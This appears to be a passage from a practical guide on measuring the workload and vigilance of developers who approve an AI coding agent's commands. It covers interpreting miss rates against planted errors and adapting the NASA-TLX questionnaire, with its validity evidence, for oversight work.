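| High | High | The person has too much to check, or is working hard without the information they need | Reduce the number of commands, or show what each one will do |
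| High | Low | The person is keeping up through extra effort | Shorten shifts and add breaks, but keep the steps that make people check |
| Low | High | The person has stopped checking, or doesn't recognize the dangers | If approvals are very fast, ask for fewer and more important ones; if not, train people or show them more |
| Low | Low | The job is manageable, or the planted errors are too easy | Try harder planted errors before adding more work |

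The supporting measures help most when workload is low and misses are high. A developer who approves commands within a second and can't say what the agent is doing has probably stopped paying attention. One who reads every command and can describe the agent's plan, but still approves dangerous commands, probably lacks the knowledge to recognize them, so concentrating harder wouldn't help.

Whatever the company changes, it should plant new errors afterwards to check that the miss rate has fallen.

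### Rewording the questionnaire for oversight

A company might want to replace some NASA-TLX items, since physical demand hardly matters for someone reviewing commands and no item covers fatigue or staying attentive. Researchers have adapted the questionnaire for other fields. The surgical version, the SURG-TLX, keeps the three demand ratings but replaces performance, effort and frustration with task complexity, situational stress and distractions. The virtual-reality version, the SIM-TLX, also asks about strain on the senses and difficulty with the controls. In both cases, the researchers tested whether the ratings changed when they made a task harder in particular ways.

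Copying the surgical version would be a mistake for oversight. It drops performance and effort, the two ratings that were most consistently related to detection in the vigilance studies that Matthews and colleagues summarize. They also list five kinds of evidence that support a test's validity, and a reworded questionnaire would need all of them again:

- *Content.* Do the items cover what makes oversight demanding, including boredom and interruptions?
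- *Response processes.* Do overseers understand the items as intended? Someone asked how hard it was "to stay alert" might rate how sleepy they felt or how hard they tried.
- *Internal structure.* Do the items belong together in one score? If attentiveness falls while frustration rises, an average could hide both.
- *Relations to other variables.* Does the time-pressure rating rise when commands arrive faster, and do any of the ratings follow the miss rate?
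- *Consequences.* Does using the scores lead to safer decisions, or do overseers learn to give whatever answer keeps their manager happy?

The study of coding overseers could provide much of this evidence if the developers also answered the new items. The safest approach is to ask the original six questions before the new ones. The company could then still calculate the raw TLX score, compare it with earlier scores, and drop any new item that added nothing.
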